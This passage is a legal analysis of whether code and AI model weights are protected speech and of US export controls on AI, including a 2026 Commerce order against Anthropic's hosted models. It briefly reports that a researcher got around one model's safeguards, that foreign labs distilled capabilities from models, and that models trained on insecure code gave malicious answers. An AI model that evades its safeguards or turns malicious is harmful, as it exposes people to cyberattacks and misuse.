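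New Jersey at first waived its right to answer the petition. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket in *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), the Court asked for a response on September 24, which usually means that at least one Justice wanted a closer look. The state filed its opposition on November 25, and the Court has not yet decided whether to hear the case. A federal trial court in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's five-factor test two weeks after the ruling and refused another publisher's request for temporary protection.

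### A file that no person reads

| Ruling | File | Test the court applied | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Karn* (1996) | Encryption source code on a disk | O'Brien, assuming the code was speech | One trial judge's ruling; sent back on appeal |
| *Bernstein* (1999) | Encryption source code | Safeguards for licensing speech | Withdrawn; binds no court |
| *Junger* (2000) | Encryption source code | Intermediate scrutiny, left for the trial court to apply | Binding in the Sixth Circuit |
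| *Corley* (2001) | Source and object code that unlocks DVDs | Intermediate scrutiny, which the law passed | Binding in the Second Circuit |
| *Defense Distributed*, Fifth Circuit (2016) | Gun files | None; the court weighed the harms | Binding there on preliminary injunctions, not on whether files are speech |
| *Defense Distributed*, Third Circuit (2026) | Gun files | None; five factors decide whether the First Amendment applies | Binding in the Third Circuit; petition pending |

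Courts have applied two competing rules to decide whether code is speech. Under the older rule, code is speech because people communicate with it, and courts consider its function only when deciding how much regulation the First Amendment allows. The Third Circuit considers function first, so the First Amendment may not protect a file that mainly makes a machine act.

A file that no one reads has a weak claim to protection under the reasoning of both the Ninth and Sixth Circuits. Judge Fletcher, writing for the Ninth Circuit, protected source code because cryptographers read it, and left open whether object code is protected. The Sixth Circuit protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and that reason does not extend to a file nobody uses that way. Even the Second Circuit, the most generous to object code, presumed that it was speech only because a programmer could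 learn something from it.

The Second and Third Circuits differ on files that someone could read but hardly anyone does, such as the object code that runs a laboratory instrument. In the Second Circuit, such a file probably counts as speech because a programmer could learn from it, so the government would have to justify a ban under intermediate scrutiny. In the Third Circuit, the owner must first show that someone uses the file, or intends to use it, to communicate. Otherwise, the ban needs only a rational basis.

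A government can often defend a ban on a dangerous tool even if the tool's code counts as speech, as it did against Corley. In 2022 the appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed that writing code is protected speech but still refused to block part of the copyright law at issue in Corley. Krause warned that treating all code as speech would endanger laws against ransomware. That fear seems exaggerated, because such laws should easily pass intermediate scrutiny.

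The choice of rule matters more for licences. Bernstein won his appeal because officials could delay a decision indefinitely and had no clear standard for making it. If his code had fallen outside the First Amendment, he could not have raised that objection, and officials could have kept the procedure. BIS's licensing of biological items is open to the same objection, so the agency would benefit considerably if courts held that a biological file was purely functional, though not much with the virus table, since any virologist can read it.

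The gun files show how hard it can be to tell whether people read a file. Many 3D design files are long lists of coordinates that nobody reads as numbers, but anyone with the right software can open one, turn the part around on a screen and change its shape. Defense Distributed says its files do not run by themselves, and that printing a gun takes more software, equipment and human judgment. The Second Circuit held in *Corley* that a brief human act, such as a click, does not turn a program's function into speech, but assembling a pistol takes far more human action than a click.

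The Third Circuit acknowledged that design files may not fit clearly into either source code or object code, and it left open whether viewing a file through software counts as reading it. AI researchers similarly use software to study model weights, which are numbers they could not interpret directly.

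## Open model weights: the 2024 NTIA inquiry and the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule

In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to study open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency that advises the President on communications policy, conducted the study. It asked for public comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its conclusions that July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

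The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, the numbers a model learns), and could pose a serious risk, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. That definition left out most biological models. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, pointed out in its comment that Evo, which generates DNA sequences, had 7 billion parameters.

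NTIA's chapter *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* suggests that limiting access to specific models trained on biological data might make biological weapons harder to design and build. But it quotes the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which knew of no published test of how much a model like Evo would help someone trying to make such weapons.

### What NTIA recommended

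NTIA compared three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting them. It chose monitoring because the evidence was "not sufficient to definitively determine" either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It assessed marginal risk, the danger that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models and other technology. The government would collect evidence through research, audits and disclosures, set thresholds for action, and measure how long open models take to match the best closed ones. The government could restrict access if the risk grew.

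NTIA acknowledged that, under this plan, proof that a model is dangerous may arrive only after a developer has built or released it. The developer cannot take back weights that people have downloaded. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released its Mixtral model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. NTIA thought takedown requests might still have some effect on very large models, since people tend to run those in commercial data centers. Such requests would not help with a biological model that fits on a laboratory's own computers. A regulator could act before release instead, but would then have less evidence to show a judge.

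NTIA gave the constitutional objection one sentence, reporting that some commenters thought the First Amendment protected sharing weights, as some courts had protected open-source software. A footnote listed these commenters and one article on the other side, but NTIA did not say who was right. It also did not name a statute that would let an agency restrict weights, saying only that the government could use existing authorities or seek new ones. These omissions were defensible in a report that recommended no immediate restriction, but any lawsuit over a restriction would begin with the constitutional and statutory questions NTIA left open.

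Monitoring can also raise First Amendment problems. CDT warned that a court might treat a requirement to report to the government before releasing a model as an informal prior restraint. But a court might instead accept the requirement because the government needs the information in time to respond to a serious risk. CDT thought the outcome was unclear and would depend on the facts.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI plan that July encouraged open weights. NTIA had warned that American restrictions would not remove the risks if other countries kept releasing comparable models. In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, about equal to an American model released some six months earlier, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*. A government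 defending a ban on similar American weights would have to explain what the ban achieves when anyone can download the Chinese ones. A ban on biological model weights might be easier to defend, because a good Chinese chatbot does not show that an equally good virus model is available.

### The dispute over weights as speech

In early 2024 there were reports that the Commerce Department was considering export controls on AI models. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and Mozilla led a letter from nearly fifty organizations and scholars warning that such controls could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue".

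CDT argued more fully in its own comment that weights are "uniquely" expressive. It conceded that they are more like a very complex database than code, and that people cannot understand them directly. But it said that weights reflect the human language or images in the training data, and that a user with the right software can get a vast range of text and pictures out of them. CDT predicted that a court would treat a licence requirement for releasing weights as a prior restraint. However, it overstated one precedent by writing that the Sixth Circuit in *Junger* found that the government had failed to justify its encryption rules. That court sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were justified.

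Writing for the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, Chilson and Whitehair (2024) argued in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)* that First Amendment protection for model weights does not depend on whether a person can read the file. They quoted the trial judge in *Bernstein*, who had compared object code to a player piano roll, whose music is protected even though the roll directs the piano rather than a musician. They said that weights likewise communicate information to a computer.

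The law professor Alan Rozenshtein replied to the letter in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He argued that code is speech only when people use it much as they use language, so that its expressive role outweighs its functional one. He thinks model weights clearly fail that test. He generally supports open models as policy but does not think the Constitution requires the government to allow them.

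Mark and Scher would protect a model's training algorithms but not its weights. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose structural plans they call functional and whose architectural plans they call expressive. The comparison gives their position little support, because engineers read structural plans, and a ban on publishing them would surely restrict speech. Their stronger point is that nobody discusses parameters one by one.

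### Whether anyone reads weights

Rozenshtein printed the source code of a tiny model next to its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can't understand the printed weights. CDT answers that people do read weights by running them.

That stretches the meaning of "read". A model's weights can produce different text for every prompt, most of which its developer never wrote or saw. CDT quotes the *Corley* court's remark that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel, and the piano roll is similar, but in both cases a novelist or composer chose what the file contains, and everyone who decodes it gets the same work.

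Both sides also read more into *Bernstein* than the courts decided. The piano roll comparison comes from a 1996 trial court ruling. The appeals court later left open whether object code is speech, but Mark and Scher write as if it had ruled that object code is not.

A better reply to Rozenshtein is that a few people do study weights. He accepts that researchers can learn something about a model through sophisticated computational analysis, and some researchers told NTIA that they need weights to study how models work inside. If a scientist sends weights to a colleague for that purpose, the Second Circuit might well recognize that as speech, and perhaps the Third would too. A company that posts weights so that customers can build products has a much weaker claim. Rozenshtein is right about how nearly everyone uses weights, but a ban that covered both the scientist and the company would probably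 restrict some speech.

### Weights as scientific exchange

Researchers also publish weights so that others can check and extend their work. CDT told NTIA about a group that used the weights of Mistral 7B, an open model, to cut the computing power needed for further training by a factor of ten. Many laboratories need open weights for such experiments because they could not afford to train a comparable model themselves.

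This makes weights useful to science but does not make them speech. Rozenshtein borrows another example from Orin Kerr, whose bank-robbery comparison the Third Circuit later used. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but the padlock is not speech. Biologists exchange virus samples for many of the same reasons AI researchers exchange weights, and it would be hard to argue that requiring a permit to ship a virus violates the First Amendment.

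Weights differ from a virus sample in that a developer makes them out of data. Rozenshtein considers the argument that weights are scientific data, like the raw output of a seismograph or a DNA sequencer, and agrees that they are in a sense a highly compressed version of the training data. But he responds that people mainly use them to make a computer do something.

That answer is less convincing for a biological model. If officials restricted a model because it had learned which mutations help a virus spread, they would be worried about facts in the weights, and the Supreme Court in *Sorrell* treated sharing facts as speech. The government would reply that it fears the model's predictions about variants nobody has measured yet. I expect a court would find that reply plausible for the weights, but not for the training data.

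Mark and Scher's distinction also has a practical weakness. If the First Amendment protects the training algorithms but not the weights, a developer may publish everything except the weights. Withholding the weights of a large chatbot would still keep the model from most people, because training one costs so much. A small biological model costs far less to train, so another laboratory might be able to train its own version from the published methods and public data.

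### Speech that people make with a model

Rozenshtein concedes the most on users' rights. He writes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though the First Amendment does not protect the game's object code as such. A limit on sharing weights might likewise violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model. But he points out that most people use hosted models such as ChatGPT and do not need the weights.

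Hosted access is not always a good substitute for open weights. Chilson and Whitehair say their institute builds tools on Mixtral partly because the institute takes part in AI policy debates and does not want to rely on a company it may disagree with. NTIA noted that open weights let health and finance firms use a model without sending their data to its developer. Judges are more willing to uphold a content-neutral limit if it leaves people other good ways to speak, so the outcome of a case could depend on how well hosted models serve such users.

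Users' speech is probably the best argument for open chatbots and image models, but it is a weak one for open biological models. A virologist who asks a model how well a variant would spread is not using it to express anything. She could claim a right to receive the answer, as CDT does for users in general, but giving vetted scientists hosted access would satisfy most of that interest.

Mark and Scher think the government could defend limits on release even if weights were speech. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, which upheld Congress's ban on training terrorist groups, and compare that training to releasing a dangerous model because both give dangerous people resources they would otherwise lack. However, publicly posted weights are closer to independent publication, which the ban did not cover. They also cite *United States v. Alavi* (2008), in which an engineer charged with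 illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech. The judge let the charge stand, but the case concerned an export, not open publication.

### Rulings on AI output and training

Courts have begun to consider whether a model's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had used the app heavily, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway declined to hold at that early stage that the words were speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

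Courts have applied ordinary speech law to material that people make with AI. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California ban on deceptive AI-altered election content, in a suit by a man who had posted a parody video of Kamala Harris. In *United States v. Anderegg* (2025), a judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of privately possessing obscene images that the defendant had allegedly made with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. The judge relied on an old Supreme Court rule protecting possession of obscenity at home, but let charges of producing and distributing such images go ahead. These rulings fit Mark and Scher's view that text or images a person makes with a model count as that person's speech, though neither court decided whether the model's weights are speech.

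It is less clear whether a developer's training choices are speech. Chilson and Whitehair argue that a rule requiring developers to train a model to give answers the government prefers would be content-based and face strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher reply that safety tests address dangerous conduct, but they admit that changing a model to pass a test can have side effects. In one experiment they cite, models trained to write insecure code sometimes gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

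In March 2026 a federal judge in Los Angeles refused to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged the law as compelled speech. The ruling offers little support for a rule that would make developers exclude virus data from training, because the California law does not restrict how developers train their models.

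### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration avoided the dispute over publication when it wrote the first export controls on model weights. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office. Most of the rule concerned where companies could send advanced AI chips, but it also added model weights to the control list as entry 4E091, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* describes.

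The entry applied only to models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, far more than anyone had used for a biological model. Companies would have needed a licence to send these models' weights almost anywhere, with an exception for some recipients from close American allies. BIS exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since controlling those would have achieved little.

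The exemption for published weights let BIS avoid a First Amendment dispute. But like the exclusion for published research, it left a gap, because a company could have escaped the licence requirement by publishing its weights.

CDT had already objected in 2024 to rules based on the amount of computation used in training, because that number does not clearly correspond to any specific risk. The objection is persuasive for biology, where a small specialized model may be more dangerous than a large general one.

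BIS also classified weights as "technology", the export rules' term for information, rather than as software, as the letter E in 4E091 indicates. A company challenging the rule would have quoted that label against the argument that weights only instruct a machine. The label would not have decided the case, but it would have made that argument harder for the government to defend.

### Unenforced, then rescinded

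Companies were supposed to start complying with the rule on May 15, 2025. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it. Some headlines treated this as the end of the rule, including Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

But Commerce had not formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, so it stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, to look into it. According to Pillsbury, GAO accepted Commerce's position that the planned rescission was not yet final. GAO also found that the instruction not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. In mid-2026,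 Miller & Chevalier (2026) still described the Diffusion Rule as neither formally rescinded nor enforced.

BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in a new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The new rule removed entry 4E091 and a related provision that extended the control to some weights produced abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). In it, BIS wrote that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The sources that seem to conflict therefore describe different dates. The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for eighteen months before BIS repealed it.

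The new rule mainly concerns remote access, in which a foreign company rents computing power from a data center without receiving the chips. BIS now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centers that sell large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries.

BIS had fairly secure authority to control closed weights, because sending a file abroad is an export in the ordinary sense. Its authority over remote access is less certain. BIS used to advise that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had backed a bill to give it power over remote access, but that Congress has not passed the bill. The government can argue that the new rule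 regulates the chips, which are exported, and that an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it already has. The argument about chips would be harder to make for a hosted AI model, because its foreign users receive only the model's outputs, not chips or weights.

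## The June 2026 Commerce order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to cut off access to two AI models that never left their developer's servers. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, had released both on June 9. Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners, while Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards, was open to the public.

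On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic faced civil and criminal penalties if it exported them without one. Lutnick gave no reasons. Under the export rules a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order also covered people inside the United States, such as a British student in Ohio, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so that night it switched both models off for everyone. Fable had been available to the public for three days, according to TechSpot.

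The reported concern was about cyber capability rather than biology, because an Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable's safeguards and officials feared it could help people attack computer systems.

On June 26, Lutnick partly eased the order in a second letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). He dropped the licence requirement for "certain trusted partners" using Mythos and for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable remained unavailable. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported on June 30 that the administration had removed the limits on both models after a Commerce review. The order had lasted eighteen days. Commerce could try the same legal theory on a hosted virus model.

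### A licence rule in a private letter

Commerce usually controls a product by adding it to a public list. It can also tell a single company by private letter that the company now needs a licence. Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American chip and chip-equipment exporters about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, and they often come before a public rule. The June letter took the same form but covered all foreigners worldwide rather than particular customers.

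An article by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq describes the two legal grounds that Lutnick cited. One is a section of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It lets Commerce impose interim controls on them, including by informing a person that he needs a licence, so the form of the order fits the statute well.

The order's subject fits less well, because the power covers only technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which Congress required to include public comment. Nobody could have commented on Fable, which was three days old. Commerce could answer that the process identifies fields, not individual products, and that BIS asked for comments in 2018 on a list of fields that included AI. But BIS was asking which technologies it should identify, so the fields on that list were only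 candidates.

The other ground is 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), which lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with military-intelligence services in named countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

Commentators disagreed about the strength of the order's legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal framework was at least plausible but doubted that it covered every kind of foreign access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* described the order's legal backing as "novel and uncertain".

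### The model as "technology"

The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. A blueprint for a missile engine is technology because engineers need it to build the engine. Lutnick did not name any item that someone needs Fable to develop, produce or use. The Mondaq article adds that Commerce had never before treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulation's definition has included the word "models" since at least 1996, long before anyone sold access to a system like Fable.

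A lot depends on what exactly Commerce meant to control. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities, which would affect very different people.

| What Commerce controls | Fit with the definition of technology | Whom the licence rule would affect |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Good | Anthropic's foreign employees who handle them, but no ordinary customer |
| Particular answers | Arguable, if someone needs the answer to make or use a controlled item | Foreign customers who ask for such answers |
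| Any use of the running model | Doubtful | Every foreign customer, whatever the request |

In the passage that The Straits Times printed, Lutnick restricted the export "of the Mythos or Fable models". Anthropic might have read those words as covering only the weights and kept serving its customers, but this would have been risky because the same letter included criminal penalties. That reading is harder to defend after the second letter, in which Lutnick wrote that trusted partners could "access" Mythos and that Anthropic therefore no longer needed a licence to export the model to them. He evidently equated access with export.

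Khawam and Schnabel had already developed the theory about answers for military information. It would have given Commerce a firmer basis, because an answer clearly reaches the customer. But as the Harvard Law Review essay points out, Lutnick did not mention individual answers or say which controlled items they might help someone build.

### Whether using a model exports it

The order's application to foreigners inside the United States depended on the deemed-export rule, which covers releases of controlled technology or source code. BIS has read "release" narrowly. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable customer types a request and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. If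 that exchange is not a release, Commerce had no authority over the British student in Ohio.

The position of a customer abroad is slightly different, because the answer does cross the border. But if Fable drafts a lease for a lawyer in Toronto, Anthropic has sent only the lease to Canada, not the model.

BIS's own advice had long supported the same conclusion. The Mondaq article cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, as the basis for the industry's view that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on BIS's website in June. An agency can change its interpretation, but judges give less weight to a new interpretation that contradicts a long-settled one. The comparison with cloud computing is inexact, because a company that rents out computing power returns the results of the customer's own calculations,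 whereas a model's answer can contain information the customer did not know. That difference helps the government only where the answer would itself be controlled technology, so it supports a rule about answers but does little to justify a ban on all use.

Commerce's most serious reply concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. If enough answers let a competitor rebuild much of the model, access to it resembles a gradual transfer of the technology. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extracted capabilities from its models this way, so it would have had trouble denying the risk.

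The Harvard Law Review essay responds with the example of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from object code, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. That seems a good answer to the claim that every use of a model is a release. It is less convincing against a narrower rule, because a laboratory that sends millions of systematic queries extracts something from the model that an ordinary customer does not. Commerce could have required a licence only for bulk querying.

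### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would amend ECRA to expressly let BIS control remote access to items subject to the EAR. Both Rozenshtein and the Mondaq article treat the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have this power.

The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court counted it against the EPA that Congress had repeatedly considered and rejected a programme like the one the agency adopted. A bill that only one chamber has passed is weaker evidence. BIS's support for the bill and its earlier statements to the cloud industry are more awkward. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, unless the Senate passes it first.

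Even if the bill had been law in June, it would not have authorized the whole order. It covers remote access to items that the EAR already control, so Commerce would still have had to show that the EAR controlled Fable.

### From named countries to every foreigner

The military-intelligence rule is tied to a list of countries that does not include Canada or the United Kingdom. In the Mondaq article, Mayer Brown's lawyers accepted that the risk from foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, given what these models could reportedly do. But they found no precedent for using the rule against every foreign person regardless of country.

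Commerce could reply that the rule covers the risk of diversion, and that an online service is unusually easy to divert. A Chinese intelligence officer can hide his location, or open an account through a company in Toronto. On this view, only a worldwide licence requirement would catch him. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban would have to rest on such a preventive argument. He thinks the argument's strength would depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards worked, which the two sides disputed.

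Anyone can hide their location on nearly any website, so the same reasoning would turn a rule about a few countries into a rule about every country. The June 26 exemption also weakens the argument. Lutnick let approved organizations give their foreign employees access, and the passage that Reddie quotes sets no limit on nationality. This suggests that he was content to rely on the organizations' own vetting, which he could have done from the start.

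ECRA's emerging-technology power has no such list. It requires Commerce to consider the destination and the likely users, and to require a licence at least for embargoed countries, but it does not limit how much further the licence requirement can extend. The order's worldwide reach therefore probably depended on this power alone. If so, it also depended on whether the government had ever properly identified models like Fable as an emerging technology.

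BIS has required a nearly worldwide licence for AI software before. In January 2020 it began requiring one to send certain software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images to any country except Canada. It used 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the regular list. The Mondaq article suggests using the same category for AI models, since BIS would then have to publish the technical features that concern it, and every developer could check whether its models had them. That would also address one of the Cato Institute's complaints, which was that other companies offered models with advanced cyber abilities and the government ought to treat like cases alike. But the 2020 control applied to sending the software abroad, not to letting foreigners use it on an American server.

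### How much a judge could review

A court would have been reluctant to second-guess the government about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the flaw grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and that other public models had the same weaknesses. Judges seldom think they are better placed than the executive to settle such a dispute. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court deferred to the government's factual judgment even while applying strict scrutiny.

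The meaning of a word such as "release" is a legal question, which judges normally decide for themselves. But ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) limits what they can do here.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied that limit in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022). BIS had put a Chinese textile company on its list of restricted foreign firms over alleged forced labor, and the company argued that human rights were not a valid reason for doing so. The court held that the company could not sue under the APA and could argue only that BIS had acted "ultra vires", or beyond its powers. To win, it had to show that BIS had plainly violated a specific command in the statute. The company failed to get an injunction. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared ultra vires claims to a "Hail Mary pass" because they rarely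 succeed.

A challenger could therefore have the better reading of the export rules and still lose. Showing that remote access is probably not a release would show only that Commerce was probably wrong, which is not enough. A constitutional claim would not have to meet that standard.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic did not sue over the June order, but its customer Legion LegalTech did, filing in the federal trial court in Washington on June 23. Legion, a company in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that some of Legion's software developers were Canadians working in Canada. That made Legion a better plaintiff than most American customers, because Commerce could argue that Anthropic had chosen to cut those customers off, while the order itself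 covered Legion's developers.

Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. In Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, gave a broader reason for the suit, asking what would stop the government from doing the same to a company such as OpenAI.

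The complaint alleges that the order exceeded ECRA and IEEPA and violated the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). *Changji Esquel*, which binds the trial court, is a serious obstacle to the APA claim. Legion could reply that Congress exempted only actions taken under ECRA from the APA, so an order that ECRA does not authorize is not exempt. But that reply would let every challenger avoid the exemption by claiming that Commerce had misread ECRA.

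Legion's more promising argument is that Fable and its answers are "informational materials". IEEPA bars the President from restricting trade in these, whatever their format. ECRA adopts this limit, although the Harvard Law Review essay describes it as one that the EAR lack. Commerce may not use ECRA to control items that IEEPA's exception protects, and ECRA's section on emerging technologies repeats this. An ultra vires claim needs a specific prohibition, and this comes much closer to one than any argument about the word "release".

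Judge Carl Nichols of the same court accepted a similar argument in 2020, when President Trump tried to use IEEPA to ban downloads of TikTok. Nichols blocked the ban partly because the videos that users exchanged were informational materials, which IEEPA does not allow the government to restrict even indirectly.

The government would argue that a dangerous model falls outside the exception, which does not cover exports that older export law controlled for national security. It could also cite the Treasury Department's reading of the exception as limited to works that already exist. Fable existed when Lutnick wrote, but that reading would still exclude answers it had not yet generated. Both arguments have some force, but neither explains why Commerce could stop Fable from doing ordinary work such as drafting a lease.

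MLex lists only statutory claims, but the order also raised a First Amendment problem. Americans have a right to receive information, and in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the Post Office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Legion's American staff could have invoked that right if a court accepted that a model's answers are speech, a question Judge Conway declined to decide in *Garcia*.

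A court would probably have treated the order as content-neutral, since it depended on who the customer was rather than on the content of the model's answers. The government would then have faced only intermediate scrutiny. But an order that blocks every answer to stop a few dangerous ones burdens a lot of harmless speech. Even a content-neutral permit rule needs standards that limit an official's discretion, and Lutnick explained in his letter how to apply for a licence but not why one was needed.

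The courts may never decide these questions. The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and no ruling has been reported. Setting aside an order that has ended would do little for Legion. But in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the government cannot end a case merely by stopping the challenged conduct, and must show that it will not resume it. Legion could rely on that holding because Commerce has not renounced its legal theory.

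### BIS's rule of November 2026

The November 2026 rule that rescinded the Diffusion Rule also covers remote access, but mainly to rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it, unusually, as the work of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS may also impose the rule's licence requirement, now in section 744.24 of the EAR, through an "is informed" letter. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

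This rule is a much more conventional control than the June order. It has a published threshold for computing power and a list of countries that includes China, and it is tied to exported hardware. It affects AI models indirectly, because a supplier needs a licence if a customer will use the rented power to train or supply models for companies from the listed countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The law firms do not describe any requirement for an ordinary foreign customer asking a question of a model like Fable. WilmerHale calls the rule a significant exception to BIS's older cloud guidance, which implies that the guidance otherwise stands.

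BIS maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies has often been illegal since 2023, when it restricted exports of chips "for an entity" based in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as the discovery of a ban that nobody had noticed. Developers of hosted models might worry that BIS could one day reinterpret "release" in the same way and announce that it had always included access to a model.

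### Anthropic's suits over the Pentagon blacklist

Anthropic's lawsuits against the government concern a different dispute, which did not involve export controls. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

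Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27 in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had not given the company a chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition of a supply-chain risk. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, which it produced after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Lin rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim.

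On September 25 the D.C. Circuit reached nearly the opposite result, upholding a parallel designation under another statute by two votes to one, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI policy. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, said Congress had been concerned with sabotage by foreign adversaries, not with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on November 18. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

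The speech that Lin protected was Anthropic's public criticism, so these rulings do not decide whether a model's weights or answers are speech. They also do not address ECRA, but they suggest a way around its limits on judicial review, since a company that can show retaliation has a constitutional claim. Anthropic would have had some evidence of retaliation in June. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. The evidence is weaker than in the Pentagon case, though, because Lutnick, not Hegseth, issued the order, and the government could point to a specific flaw that an outside company had reported.

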